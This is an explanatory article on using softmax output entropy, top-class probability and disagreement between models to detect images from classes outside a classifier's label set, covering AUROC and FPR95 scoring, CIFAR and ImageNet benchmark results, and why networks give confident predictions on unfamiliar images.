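# Classifier output entropy and disagreement between models on images from unknown classes

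## What are output entropy, model disagreement and images outside the training classes?

An image classifier is a model, now usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, called its label set. K is the number of classes in the label set. Output entropy measures how widely the classifier spreads its probability over these classes for one picture. Model disagreement measures how much two or more classifiers differ on the same picture. Researchers study both as possible signs that a picture shows something not on the list. They call the task of detecting such pictures out-of-distribution (OOD) detection or, in a related line of research, open-set recognition.

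The usual small test case is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Its ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck (Becktor, Schöller and colleagues, 2023, *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*). An ordinary classifier trained on these classes gives an image of an apple one of the ten labels. An ideal system would detect that the apple is outside its label set, as *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) explains with the same example.

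### Why the probabilities leave no room for "none of these"

The last layer of the network computes one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Every pᵢ is positive, and they sum to one. Suppose the classifier gives the apple a logit of 3 for frog, 2 for bird and 0 for each of the other eight classes. The exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and eight ones, which add up to 35.5, so the probabilities are 0.57 for frog, 0.21 for bird and about 0.03 for each of the other classes.

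Subtracting 10 from all ten logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the common factor exp(−10) cancels from the numerator and denominator. Softmax keeps only the differences between logits and discards any information in their overall level. For example, one logit of −5 and nine of −15 give the leading class a probability of 99.96%, even though every logit is negative.

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, trace the problem to this closed design. Their examples include a photograph of rocks that a network labelled as a baseball and a fish that it labelled as a hammerhead shark. They also point out that a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, which shrinks the denominator. Adding an eleventh class called "other" helps only with the kinds of unknown objects a developer thought to collect, which can't cover everything.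 Bendale and Boult instead replaced softmax with OpenMax, a layer that doesn't require the probabilities of the known classes to sum to one. It estimates the probability of an unknown class from how far the network's scores lie from those of correctly classified training images.

Most classifiers in use still use softmax, though, so we can only hope that an unfamiliar object will lead the classifier to spread probability across many classes, with none far ahead.

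### Output entropy and the top probability

Output entropy puts a number on that spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The sum runs over all K classes, and a class with zero probability contributes nothing. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. H is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all classes are equally probable. For ten classes, the maximum is 2.30 nats. Because the maximum rises with K, comparisons between label sets often use normalised entropy, H divided by ln K.

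The maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability of the top class, is a simpler alternative to entropy. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed it as the baseline for later detectors to improve on. A low MSP, like a high entropy, suggests that the image may be misclassified or come from outside the training classes.

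The two can come apart. Take a ten-class output of 0.5 for cat, 0.5 for dog and nothing for the rest. Its MSP is 0.5 and its entropy 0.69 nats. Take another with 0.5 for cat and the remaining half in nine equal shares. The MSP is still 0.5, but the entropy is 1.79 nats. MSP cannot separate a choice between two candidates from a vague preference over the whole list. The two scores can even rank a pair of images in opposite orders: an output of 0.6 plus nine equal shares has a higher MSP than the even split between cat and dog, so it looks more certain, and yet its entropy is 1.55 nats, more than double. (With only two classes this cannot happen, since the top probability then fixes the entropy.)

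Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score based on the divergence of the output from a uniform distribution. This score equals ln K − H, so it orders images exactly as entropy does. Its results correlated highly with those of MSP, so the difference between entropy and MSP may not often matter in practice.

High entropy can also have more than one cause. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, consider two inputs to a network trained on handwritten digits. The network should be unsure about a scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7 because the classes overlap there (aleatoric uncertainty). It should be unsure about a picture of clothing because its training data included no clothing (epistemic uncertainty). Only the clothing belongs to an unknown class, but both inputs could produce the same entropy, so entropy alone does not distinguish the two kinds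 of uncertainty.

### Unknown classes against changed conditions

An unknown-class image, such as the apple, is one whose true class is missing from the label set. Zhang and colleagues stress that a blurry photograph of a dog is not an unknown-class image, because "dog" is still the right answer and the classifier should give it. The same is true of a dog in fog, in a sketch or photographed with a different camera. Researchers call the arrival of new classes semantic shift, and a change of appearance within known classes covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent, so an image can have either or both. *COOkeD* (2025) gives the usual scoring rule, which is that a detector should flag images with semantic shift and accept those with only covariate shift.

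Detectors do not separate new classes from changes in appearance very well. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading methods relied so heavily on changes in appearance that they could easily mistake known classes under new conditions for unknown ones. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tested this with a cleaner set of images. They started with ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of 1,000 classes, and drew unknown classes from the larger ImageNet-21K, which was collected by the same process, to keep differences in camera and style small. Their final set has 31,807 images from 637 classes. Across nine detectors and 13 network architectures, the newer detectors were even more sensitive to covariate shift than MSP was. In one example, zooming in on an ostrich did not change the predicted class, but the image's rank fell by 38.4% and 39.6% under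 two of the newer detectors. The nine scores did not include entropy, so the study provides only indirect evidence about it, through the closely related MSP.

Building the set also showed that "unknown class" is hard to define. An earlier collection had counted "pastry dough" as unknown although ImageNet-1K has a class for dough. Violins and violas are almost impossible to tell apart in a photograph unless they lie side by side. A classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, and it is then unclear whether a cat is a new class or an unusual example of an old one. The researchers spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand and another six reviewing the result. In a less carefully built set, a detector may seem to miss an unknown image only because the image was mislabeled.

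Some recent work uses a different definition, known as failure detection, that counts an image as out-of-distribution if the model misclassifies it. A cat that the CIFAR-10 network labels "dog" would then be out-of-distribution. Under the class-based definition, the image still belongs to a known class, so flagging it for high entropy is a false alarm.

Unknown classes also differ in how close they are to the known ones. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a shared benchmark for these methods, classifies a dataset as near-OOD if only the classes are new and far-OOD if the style or domain has clearly changed too. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the updated benchmark by Zhang and colleagues puts CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet in the near group, since both show objects such as bottles and apples. The far group contains handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The benchmark excludes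 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from the scene collection because they overlap with known classes.

This scheme doesn't work for ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are too varied to give "near" a clear meaning. Zhang and colleagues instead sorted the ImageNet test sets by how hard existing detectors found them, and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) does the same. That near sets are harder is therefore an empirical result for CIFAR-10 but nearly true by definition for ImageNet. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) sort the sets into near, mid and far by measuring distance with the features of CLIP, a model trained on images and text. They find that the house numbers are mid-distance from the CIFAR collections but far from Tiny ImageNet.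 Nearness depends on both the training and test datasets, so the same picture can be near for one model and far for another.

### Scoring a detector

An entropy detector accepts images with entropy below a chosen threshold as known and rejects those above it as unknown. Accuracy is a poor measure of such a detector because, if 99 in 100 images are known, a detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate but detects no unknown images. Studies therefore report two other figures, which a toy set of seven images can illustrate. Suppose four known-class images have entropies of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.5 nats, and three unknown-class images have entropies of 0.3, 1.2 and 2.0 nats.

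AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen unknown-class image gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen known-class one. Calculating it doesn't require a threshold. The toy set has twelve such pairs. The unknown image at 0.3 scores higher than two known images, the one at 1.2 scores higher than three, and the one at 2.0 scores higher than all four. The unknown image therefore scores higher in nine of the twelve pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect separation would give 100%.

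FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of unknown-class images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known-class images, so lower is better. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) describes it in terms of accepting and rejecting images. With only four known images, the threshold has to accept all of them, so it is 1.5 nats. The detector then also accepts two of the three unknown images, which gives an FPR95 of 67%.

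A few known images with high scores can raise FPR95 a lot. If the known image at 1.5 had scored 0.5 instead, AUROC would rise only from 75% to 83%, while FPR95 would drop by half, to 33%. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) reports a similar gap between the two metrics for the MSP baseline on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures as the unknowns. AUROC was 95.3%, but FPR95 was 34.7%, so more than a third of the unknown images were accepted as known.

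AUROC depends only on how scores rank, so a network can be very confident about noise and still be useful for detecting it. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a digit classifier, which gave its top class an average probability of 91%. MSP still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits usually scored even higher.

Becktor and colleagues found that papers compute FPR95 in two opposite ways, yet cite one another's figures. Some treat known-class images as the positives, as above, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still does so. Others set the threshold to catch 95% of the unknown images and measure the share of known images wrongly rejected. On the original toy set, the second convention means catching all three unknown images, with a threshold at 0.3 nats. This also rejects two of the four known images,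 so FPR95 is 50% instead of 67%. OpenOOD switched from the first convention to the second between its 2022 and 2023 versions. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

### Disagreement between models

Suppose two classifiers with the same ten CIFAR-10 classes both receive the apple. One gives "bird" a probability of 0.98 and the other gives "ship" 0.98, with the remainder spread evenly over the other classes. Each output has an entropy of only 0.14 nats, but the models strongly disagree. If both instead return 0.5 for bird and 0.5 for frog, each entropy is 0.69 nats and there is no disagreement. Entropy is calculated from a single output, while disagreement compares the outputs of several models, so the value of one doesn't determine the value of the other.

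How much two models disagree also depends on the measure. The crudest check is whether their top classes match. If one model returns 0.51 for bird and 0.49 for frog, and the other returns the reverse, they fail this check even though their outputs are almost identical. A distance between the two lists of probabilities would be close to zero. For an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task, a common choice is mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged output minus the average entropy of the members' outputs. All of these measures assume that the models share a label set.

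### Explanations of a prediction

An attribution map, also called a saliency map, scores each part of an image by its influence on a chosen output. A simple way to make one is to cover the image patch by patch and record how far the probability of the chosen class falls. If the apple hangs from a branch, for example, the classifier might return "bird" with a probability of 0.60. Covering the apple lowers that to 0.58, while covering the branch lowers it to 0.15. The map gives the branch a high score, so a developer can see that the network was responding to the branch.

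Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. Stability is how little the explanation changes when the image changes slightly or someone retrains the model. Neither requires the prediction to be right. The map of the branch may be perfectly faithful to a wrong answer. A map that always highlights the centre of the picture is perfectly stable but useless to a developer.

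### The three links to test

The most direct link is between entropy and unknown classes. If it holds, apples should get higher entropies than cats and trucks, and AUROC measures how reliably they do. A second link is between entropy and disagreement. If it holds, the images on which one model has high entropy should be those on which a second model gives a different answer. The arithmetic above does not guarantee this, so it depends on how trained networks behave. The last link is between both signals and explanations. Developers would most like this one to hold, because they could then trust an attribution map whenever entropy is low and the models agree. Experiments on these links use different images and models, and evidence for one link does not establish another. For example, two networks could agree with full confidence that the apple is a bird while both of their attribution maps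 fail to highlight the branch.

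## How often does entropy flag an image from an unknown class?

Output entropy usually detects unknown classes with an AUROC between 80% and 91% for a network trained from scratch on a standard dataset of small images. The AUROC can exceed 99% for a pre-trained network when the test images are quite different from its training images. For an ImageNet network, it is close to 50% on some unknown classes, which is no better than guessing. Most of this variation comes from which test images are used and how the network was trained. Using entropy instead of MSP usually adds less than one percentage point.

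### Networks trained on small images

The earliest results are for MSP, from 2016. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SUN, a collection of photographs of 397 kinds of scene. MSP reached an AUROC of 95%, and 91% when the same kind of network was trained on CIFAR-100 instead. They also trained a simple three-layer network on handwritten digits. MSP then reached 96% on handwritten characters from another collection but only 85% on printed letters, even though the handwritten characters look more like the training data. Resemblance to a human eye was therefore a poor guide to which unknown images would be harder to detect.

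Pearce and colleagues compared MSP with entropy more systematically in 2021. They trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, on each of five image collections in turn and used the other four as unknown images. The collections were handwritten digits (MNIST), small grey pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Over five runs, the average AUROC was 87.7% for MSP and 88.4% for entropy.

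They then repeated the test with EfficientNet-B1, a network pre-trained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it separately on satellite pictures, cancer images, pets, flowers and beans. MSP averaged 99.0% and entropy 99.5%. Pre-training probably explains part of the improvement, but the second test also used a different network and different images, and a satellite picture has almost nothing in common with a photograph of a cat. Pearce and colleagues warn that their unknown images came from arbitrary, unrelated datasets and that softmax scores may do worse on other kinds of unknown images.

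A recent test on CIFAR-10 produced figures similar to the older ones. In *Generative Cross-Entropy*, Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026) propose a new training loss, the quantity a network minimises as it learns. They compare it with ordinary cross-entropy, which penalises a network for giving the correct class a low probability. They used CIFAR-100 as the near unknown set and house numbers as the far one. The table shows their results for ordinary cross-entropy alongside those for ResNet-18.

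| Training set | Unknown images | Network | MSP AUROC | Entropy AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Other four collections | ResNet-18 | 96.3% | 96.3% | Pearce and colleagues |
| Fashion-MNIST | Other four collections | ResNet-18 | 87.4% | 88.7% | Pearce and colleagues |
| SVHN | Other four collections | ResNet-18 | 90.7% | 90.9% | Pearce and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Other four collections | ResNet-18 | 85.4% | 85.7% | Pearce and colleagues |
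| CIFAR-100 | Other four collections | ResNet-18 | 78.6% | 80.6% | Pearce and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 or VGG-19 | 86.1% | 86.2% | Zhan and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | ResNet-50 or VGG-19 | 88.2% | 88.4% | Zhan and colleagues |

Zhan and colleagues trained both ResNet-50 and VGG-19 networks but did not say which produced these scores. They also did not say how many training images they used for this test, which matters because much of their work concerns subsets of only 2,000 or 5,000 images.

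Each figure is an average over five networks with the same design and training data but different random seeds, which set the starting weights and other random choices in training. For entropy on CIFAR-100 images, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.5 points. On house numbers it was 3.4 points, because some networks labelled them very confidently and others did not. The far set was only about two points easier than the near set on average, so it could easily have been harder for any one network.

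Entropy's advantage over MSP is consistent but small. Zhan and colleagues tested six training losses on two unknown sets, and entropy beat MSP in all twelve comparisons, by 0.15 to 0.54 points. In most of them, results varied more than that from seed to seed. The largest gain in the table, two points, is for the network with 100 classes, perhaps because the probabilities below the top one can vary more there.

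### ImageNet classes from easy to hard

These small collections offer only a few kinds of unknown image. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?*, built a much larger test for 484 networks that had learned the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. (They published updated versions of this work as two separate papers in 2023.)

They started from the larger ImageNet-21K and removed the 1,000 known classes, along with any broader or narrower category of a known class. For example, they removed "bear" because "brown bear" is a known class. That left 12,563 unknown classes with 200 images each. For each network, they measured the average confidence on 150 images from each class and sorted the classes by this average. They then picked eleven groups of 1,000 classes at equal steps along the list, from level 0, where the network was least confident,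 to level 10, where it was most confident. They used the remaining 50 images per class for testing.

Detection got steadily worse from level to level, and at level 10 all the networks were close to chance. Some of this decline is built into the method, since the levels are sorted by the same score that the test evaluates. Even so, each network had about a thousand of the 12,563 unknown classes on which its confidence hardly differed from its confidence on known classes. An average AUROC doesn't show these classes, and a user whose unknown images come from them gets almost no warning.

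The hard classes also differed between networks. At each level, the groups chosen for the 484 networks together included every unknown class, so a class that is hard for one network to detect may be easy for another.

To compare entropy with MSP, Galil and colleagues rebuilt the eleven groups using entropy as the measure of confidence, so that each score was tested on its own hardest classes. Groups chosen to be hard for MSP would have given entropy an unfair advantage. For the median network, entropy did better than MSP at every level except 7, 8 and 9. Unfortunately, those levels contain the classes that are difficult but not yet impossible for a network to detect.

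Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, did particularly well, and a large one (ViT-L/16) was best at every level. Networks that were more accurate on known classes also tended to be better detectors, with a rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC of 0.65 at the middle level (1 would mean identical rankings).

### Training recipes that raise accuracy and hurt detection

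The 484 networks differ in both design and training, and the correlation between accuracy and detection disappears in a study that keeps the design fixed. Developers therefore can't assume that the most accurate network is also the best detector.

Krumpl and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, evaluated 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet-1K. The versions differed in training choices such as how to distort the images and how long to train. They ran 21 detectors on eight sets of unknown images, ranging from classes similar to the training classes to handwritten digits and synthetic images. The correlation between the models' accuracy and average AUROC was 0.04.

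The original recipe gave an accuracy of 76.2% and an average AUROC of 89.1%. A newer recipe from torchvision, a widely used library of ready-made vision models, raised accuracy to 80.9% but lowered the average AUROC to 74.3%. The AUROC averages cover all 21 detectors, which include MSP but not plain entropy, so the drop for entropy alone could be larger or smaller. Still, a developer who downloads the newer version for its higher accuracy may get a much worse detector without noticing.

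Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found the same drop in torchvision's later models. They explain it in terms of the largest logit, the winning class's raw score, and attribute it to some of the newer recipes' augmentations, which are distortions applied to training images. Correcting these augmentations, either during training or afterwards, improved detection and kept accuracy high.

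The training techniques in the newer recipe could cause this. MixUp blends two training images and trains the network to divide its probability between their classes. CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another and divides the label in the same way. Label smoothing takes a little probability away from the correct class and shares it among all the others. Each technique discourages full confidence, which holds down the largest logit on known images. If the largest logit on unknown images does not fall by as much, the two groups move closer together, and any score based on how far the largest logit exceeds the others separates them less well.

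Several of Krumpl and colleagues' results fit this account. CutMix on its own gave an average AUROC of 79.7%, and MixUp gave 84.1%. AugMix combines several distorted copies of the same image, so the label doesn't have to be divided. It gave 89.7%, slightly better than the original recipe. Distorting the training images therefore did not in itself lower the AUROC.

The newer torchvision network also had a calibration error of 41 points, compared with 3.6 for the original. Calibration error is the average gap between a network's top probability and its accuracy. A network that is right 81% of the time can be overconfident by at most 19 points on average, so most of the gap must be underconfidence, meaning that the network gave low top probabilities to images it classified correctly.

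But low confidence cannot be the whole explanation. Another modern recipe, A3 from the timm library, had a calibration error of only 6.6 points and an average AUROC of 79.1%. Across all 56 networks, calibration error was only weakly correlated with detection (−0.17), with little or no relation among the modern recipes.

The training loss matters too. On house numbers, which are far from the training classes, Zhan and colleagues' new loss raised the AUROC of entropy from 88.4% to 94.9%. It divides the probability the network gives to an image's class by the total probability it gives to that class across the training batch, so the network cannot lower the loss by raising its confidence on every image at once. The Brier loss, an older loss based on squared errors, did nearly as well at 93.8%. On CIFAR-100 images, which are nearer, all six losses gave an AUROC between 86.2% and 87.2%, so changing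 the loss made little difference.

A training recipe can also suit one detector and not another. Krumpl and colleagues attributed 34% of the variation in AUROC to the type of unknown image, 10% to the network, 7% to the detector, and another 21% to particular pairings of network and detector. So a ranking of detectors on one ResNet-50 is weak evidence about their ranking on another ResNet-50.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier reached a similar conclusion with other networks and smaller image collections. Simple scores based on the class probabilities were best at catching misclassified images from known classes, but other kinds of score tended to do better on unknown classes. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes were strongest when the unknown classes were similar to the known ones, and scores based on the geometry of the network's internal features became more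 competitive as the images grew less familiar. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the best scores were mostly those that measure how much of an image's features a simplified model of the training data fails to reproduce. The paper's rankings use measures other than AUROC, so the size of these differences can't be compared with the figures above.

They also tried to predict which detectors would suit a new network using only the geometry of its features on training images, such as how tightly the images of each class cluster. They fitted the predictor on one network design, VGG-13, and applied it to another, ResNet-18. Compared with always using the strongest single detector, its shortlists cut the average shortfall from the best available detector by 55% to 80%. So a developer may be able to tell whether a softmax score is a sensible choice before seeing any unknown images.

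### Unknown images that show known classes

The type of unknown image was the largest source of variation in Krumpl and colleagues' experiment, so errors in the test images can badly distort the results. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways in which a supposedly unknown image can belong to a known class. The unknown and known labels may be near-synonyms, like "African bush elephant" and "African elephant". One category may include the other, as "food" includes "corn". Or the label may leave out part of the picture. For example, a photograph labelled "athlete" can also show a T-shirt, which is a known class.

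Galil and colleagues removed broader and narrower categories, which deals with overlaps such as corn and food. Removing them does not help with the athlete, because "athlete" is neither a broader nor a narrower category than "T-shirt", so somebody has to look at the picture.

Test images that are labelled "unknown" but show a known class can lower a detector's measured AUROC by several points. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 90% on images that really are unknown, but one in ten of the test's "unknown" images shows a known class and scores like an ordinary known image. The detector would rank such an image as more likely to be unknown than a known image only half the time, so the measured AUROC would be 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%. If two in ten are wrong, it drops to 82%. Even a perfect detector could not score above 95% on the first test or 90% on the second.

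Long and colleagues argue that cleaning the labels cannot fully solve the problem, because no sharp line separates known classes from unknown ones. They compare this to the sorites paradox, which asks how many grains of sand you can take from a heap before it stops being a heap. They therefore measured how far each ImageNet-21K image lies from its nearest neighbour in ImageNet-1K, using features from CLIP, a model trained on images and text. They split the features into one part for content and another for appearance, each with eight levels.

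They then ran detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. The AUROC of MSP rose by about 5.6 points with each step away from the known content, or roughly 39 points from the first level to the last. Each added level of difference in appearance lowered it by about two points. But on computer-generated images with extreme styles, such as paper cut-outs, odder styles made the images easier for many detectors to flag.

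With a slope that steep, the same network can score high or low depending on how many borderline images a benchmark includes. Some of the low scores near the boundary are fair, though. The lowest level could include both an African bush elephant that the network confidently calls an African elephant, which is not an error, and a new species of bird that it confidently gives the name of a known one, which is the mistake the detector was supposed to catch.

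Test sets can also be biased against particular networks. ImageNet-O, an earlier set of hard unknown images, consists of pictures that ResNet-50 failed to detect as unknown. Galil and colleagues found that ResNet-50 did very badly on it, while many other networks did quite well. Comparisons on ImageNet-O therefore disadvantage ResNet-50 and similar networks.

### What an AUROC of 87% means for a user

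Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale, which they called debatable, that rates an AUROC between 80% and 90% as "good". At an AUROC of 87%, the unknown-class image has the higher entropy in 87 of 100 pairs made up of one known-class and one unknown-class image. But a deployed system gets one image at a time, usually from a known class, and must compare that image's entropy with a fixed threshold.

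Suppose a wildlife project runs 10,000 photographs through a classifier, and 5% of them, or 500, show animals outside its label set. To turn an AUROC into error rates we need the shape of the two groups of scores. The simplest assumption is that the scores of known and unknown images follow two bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 87% then fixes how far apart the curves are, and the project can choose among thresholds like these:

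| Threshold | Known images flagged | Unknown images missed | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 95% of known images | 475 of 9,500 (5%) | 260 of 500 (52%) | 34% |
| Equal error rates | 1,995 of 9,500 (21%) | 105 of 500 (21%) | 17% |
| Catch 95% of unknown images | 4,940 of 9,500 (52%) | 25 of 500 (5%) | 9% |

With the first threshold, the project's staff would check 715 photographs and find 240 unknown animals. Another 260 would be recorded as known species. With the last threshold, they would miss only 25, but they would have to check more than half of all the photographs, so the classifier would save them little work.

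The 52% is realistic, even though real scores do not follow perfect bell curves. Six of the 56 networks Krumpl and colleagues tested had an average AUROC between 86.4% and 87.5%, and the average FPR95 of those six ranged from 40% to 55%.

The proportion of flags that are correct depends on the share of unknown images as well as the threshold. If only 1% of the photographs showed unknown animals, the first threshold would flag 495 known images and 48 unknown ones, so 9% of the flags would be correct. The AUROC would still be 87%, because it does not depend on how common unknown images are.

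The first threshold is also the only one the project could set without a collection of unknown animals, because it depends only on the scores of known images. The staff would know that they were flagging 5% of known photographs, but not how many unknown ones they were missing. That number can vary between seeds, as it would in Zhan and colleagues' test on house numbers. On the same bell-curve assumption, a network one standard deviation below the average AUROC in that test would miss 57% of unknown images, and a network one standard deviation above it would miss 37%.

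Some of the false alarms would still be useful. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that MSP separates correct from incorrect answers on CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 93%, so known images with uncertain outputs are often ones that the network gets wrong. But MSP has trouble telling these images from unknown ones. Its AUROC for detecting unknown images fell sharply when Krumpl and colleagues compared them only with misclassified known ones. Staff who open a flagged photograph may find an animal that the classifier was never trained on, or a familiar one in bad light that it would have misclassified.

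## Why do some unfamiliar images get confident predictions?

A classifier learns features that separate its known classes from one another, and an unfamiliar object can have some of the same features. A network trained to tell cars from trucks can classify a dog as a truck with near-certainty. Softmax makes this worse by turning large logits into near-certain predictions, whatever the image shows. But training also has side effects that lower confidence on unfamiliar images, which is why entropy can detect unknown classes at all.

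### How larger features produce confidence

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an image logits of 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the entropy is 0.83 nats. Multiplying the logits by five gives 10, 5 and 0. The classes keep their order, but the gap between the first two grows from 1 to 5. Because softmax depends on the gaps between logits, the top probability rises to 0.993 and the entropy falls to 0.04 nats.

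Logits grow like this when the features behind them grow. The last hidden layer of the network describes an image with a list of numbers, its feature vector z. Each class has a weight vector w of the same size. Leaving out a small constant, the logit of a class is

logit = |w| × |z| × cos θ

where |w| and |z| are the lengths of the two vectors and θ is the angle between them. The angle shows how well the pattern of features matches the class, and |z| shows how strong the features are. If |z| becomes five times as long while the angles stay the same, every logit becomes five times as large. An image can therefore get a confident prediction from strong features that match a class only moderately well.

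### ReLU networks far from their training data

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) studied what happens as an input moves ever further from the training data. The result applies to networks that use ReLU, a common function that replaces negative values inside the network with zero. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each one, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

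They take one input and increase a single number in it without end, keeping the others fixed. The regions are convex, so a straight path that leaves one can't come back to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the path must eventually stay in one for good, and from there each logit rises or falls at a constant rate. Suppose three logits start at zero and change by 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 per unit. After 10 units they are 3, 2 and −1, and the top class has a probability of 0.72. After 100 units they are 30, 20 and −10, and its probability is 0.99995. In the limit the top probability reaches 1 and the entropy falls to zero. (Hein and colleagues had proved a similar result in 2019 for inputs that grow in every dimension at once.)

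The proof requires two things in the final region: every logit must depend on every input number, and no two logits may change at the same rate, since logits tied for the largest would share the probability. With only the first condition, Ulmer and Cinà prove that the uncertainty settles at a fixed level, but not necessarily a low one. This weaker result also covers the entropy and mutual information of ensembles. For example, if half the members settle on "bird" and half on "ship", the entropy of their average output stays at 0.69 nats however far the input moves.

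Photographs can't follow this path indefinitely, because pixel values have a fixed range. Pearce and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether a handwritten digit with magnified pixel values should count as unfamiliar. Ulmer and Cinà illustrated their theorem with synthetic two-dimensional points arranged in two crescents, not with images. The theorem is more directly relevant to tables of medical measurements, where a value can lie far outside its usual range. For photographs, it shows that a ReLU network's design doesn't guarantee higher entropy on stranger inputs, but not how often an ordinary unknown object gets a confident prediction.

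### Why confidence is still informative

Pearce and colleagues instead asked why softmax detects unknown classes fairly well even though nobody trains it to. They attribute this to two side effects of ordinary training.

One factor is how the classes are arranged. Minimising the usual loss tends to spread the classes' weight vectors evenly, at 120 degrees from one another if there are three classes, and to gather the images of each class around its own vector. This leaves wide areas where no class dominates, and unknown images can land there. To test the effect of this arrangement, Pearce and colleagues trained a small network on three kinds of handwritten digit, with the weight vectors frozen in various positions, and used pictures of clothing as the unknown images. Every version classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly, but the AUROC for separating digits from clothing was high only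 when the vectors were evenly spread or learned during training.

A convolutional filter responds strongly when a patch of the image matches a pattern it learned in training. An unfamiliar object usually has fewer of these patterns, or unusual combinations of them, so its feature vector tends to be shorter and less closely aligned with any class. Both changes raise the output entropy.

Pearce and colleagues combine the two effects in a simplified formula for the top probability:

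p = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−|z| (c + 1/(K − 1))))

Here c is the cosine of the angle between the feature vector and the best-matching class. The formula assumes an even arrangement, weight vectors of length one, and equally poor matches with all the other classes. The table shows its values for ten classes.

| Length of feature vector | Match with best class (c) | Top probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
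| 10 | 0.9 | 0.9996 | 0.004 nats |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.70 nats |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.65 nats |

They also looked for filtering directly. They shrank handwritten digits to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels, trained a network on them, and then gave it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified most confidently were noisy but contained traces of digit shapes.

Tighter class clusters don't always help, however. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that detection got worse with a training term that makes clusters more compact. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites an earlier finding that networks with nearly perfectly tight clusters separate unknown images less well. *BootOOD* (2025) keeps the tight clusters but also trains the network to give artificial "unknown" examples shorter feature vectors, and reports better detection with both MSP and entropy. This may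 be because tightening the clusters discards details that would have distinguished an unknown object, while shortening the object's feature vector directly lowers the network's confidence.

### The causes of the remaining failures

Pearce and colleagues found that entropy had an average AUROC of 88.4% in their ResNet-18 tests, 11.6 points short of perfect. They changed the score one step at a time to estimate how much of this shortfall came from each of several causes.

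The first check was for saturation, which occurs when the top probability rounds to exactly 1 for both known and unknown images, so they can't be ranked. Dividing the logits by ten before computing the entropy fixes this, but it made no difference for ResNet-18.

Pearce and colleagues then replaced entropy with a density score, which uses a statistical model of the training images' feature vectors to measure how unlikely a new image's features are. This raised the average AUROC by 4.2 points. They attribute the gain to two problems that affect entropy but not density. Some unknown images land beyond the training clusters, where softmax is even more confident, and some known images are ambiguous and rightly have high entropy.

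They attribute the remaining 7.4 points to feature overlap, where an image from a known class and one from an unknown class have the same or nearly the same feature vector. No score computed from those features can separate such images.

| Training set | Shortfall from extrapolation and ambiguous known images | Shortfall from feature overlap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.2 points | 0.5 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.7 points | 1.5 points |
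| SVHN | 2.3 points | 6.8 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.6 points | 10.7 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.0 points | 17.5 points |
| Average | 4.2 points | 7.4 points |

The causes differ greatly between simple and complex images, which the averages don't show. Extrapolation and ambiguity explain most failures on small grey pictures of digits and clothing, while overlap is the main cause for the three collections of colour photographs. The overlap figures may be somewhat too high because any error in the density model also counts as overlap, though Pearce and colleagues put considerable effort into tuning the model.

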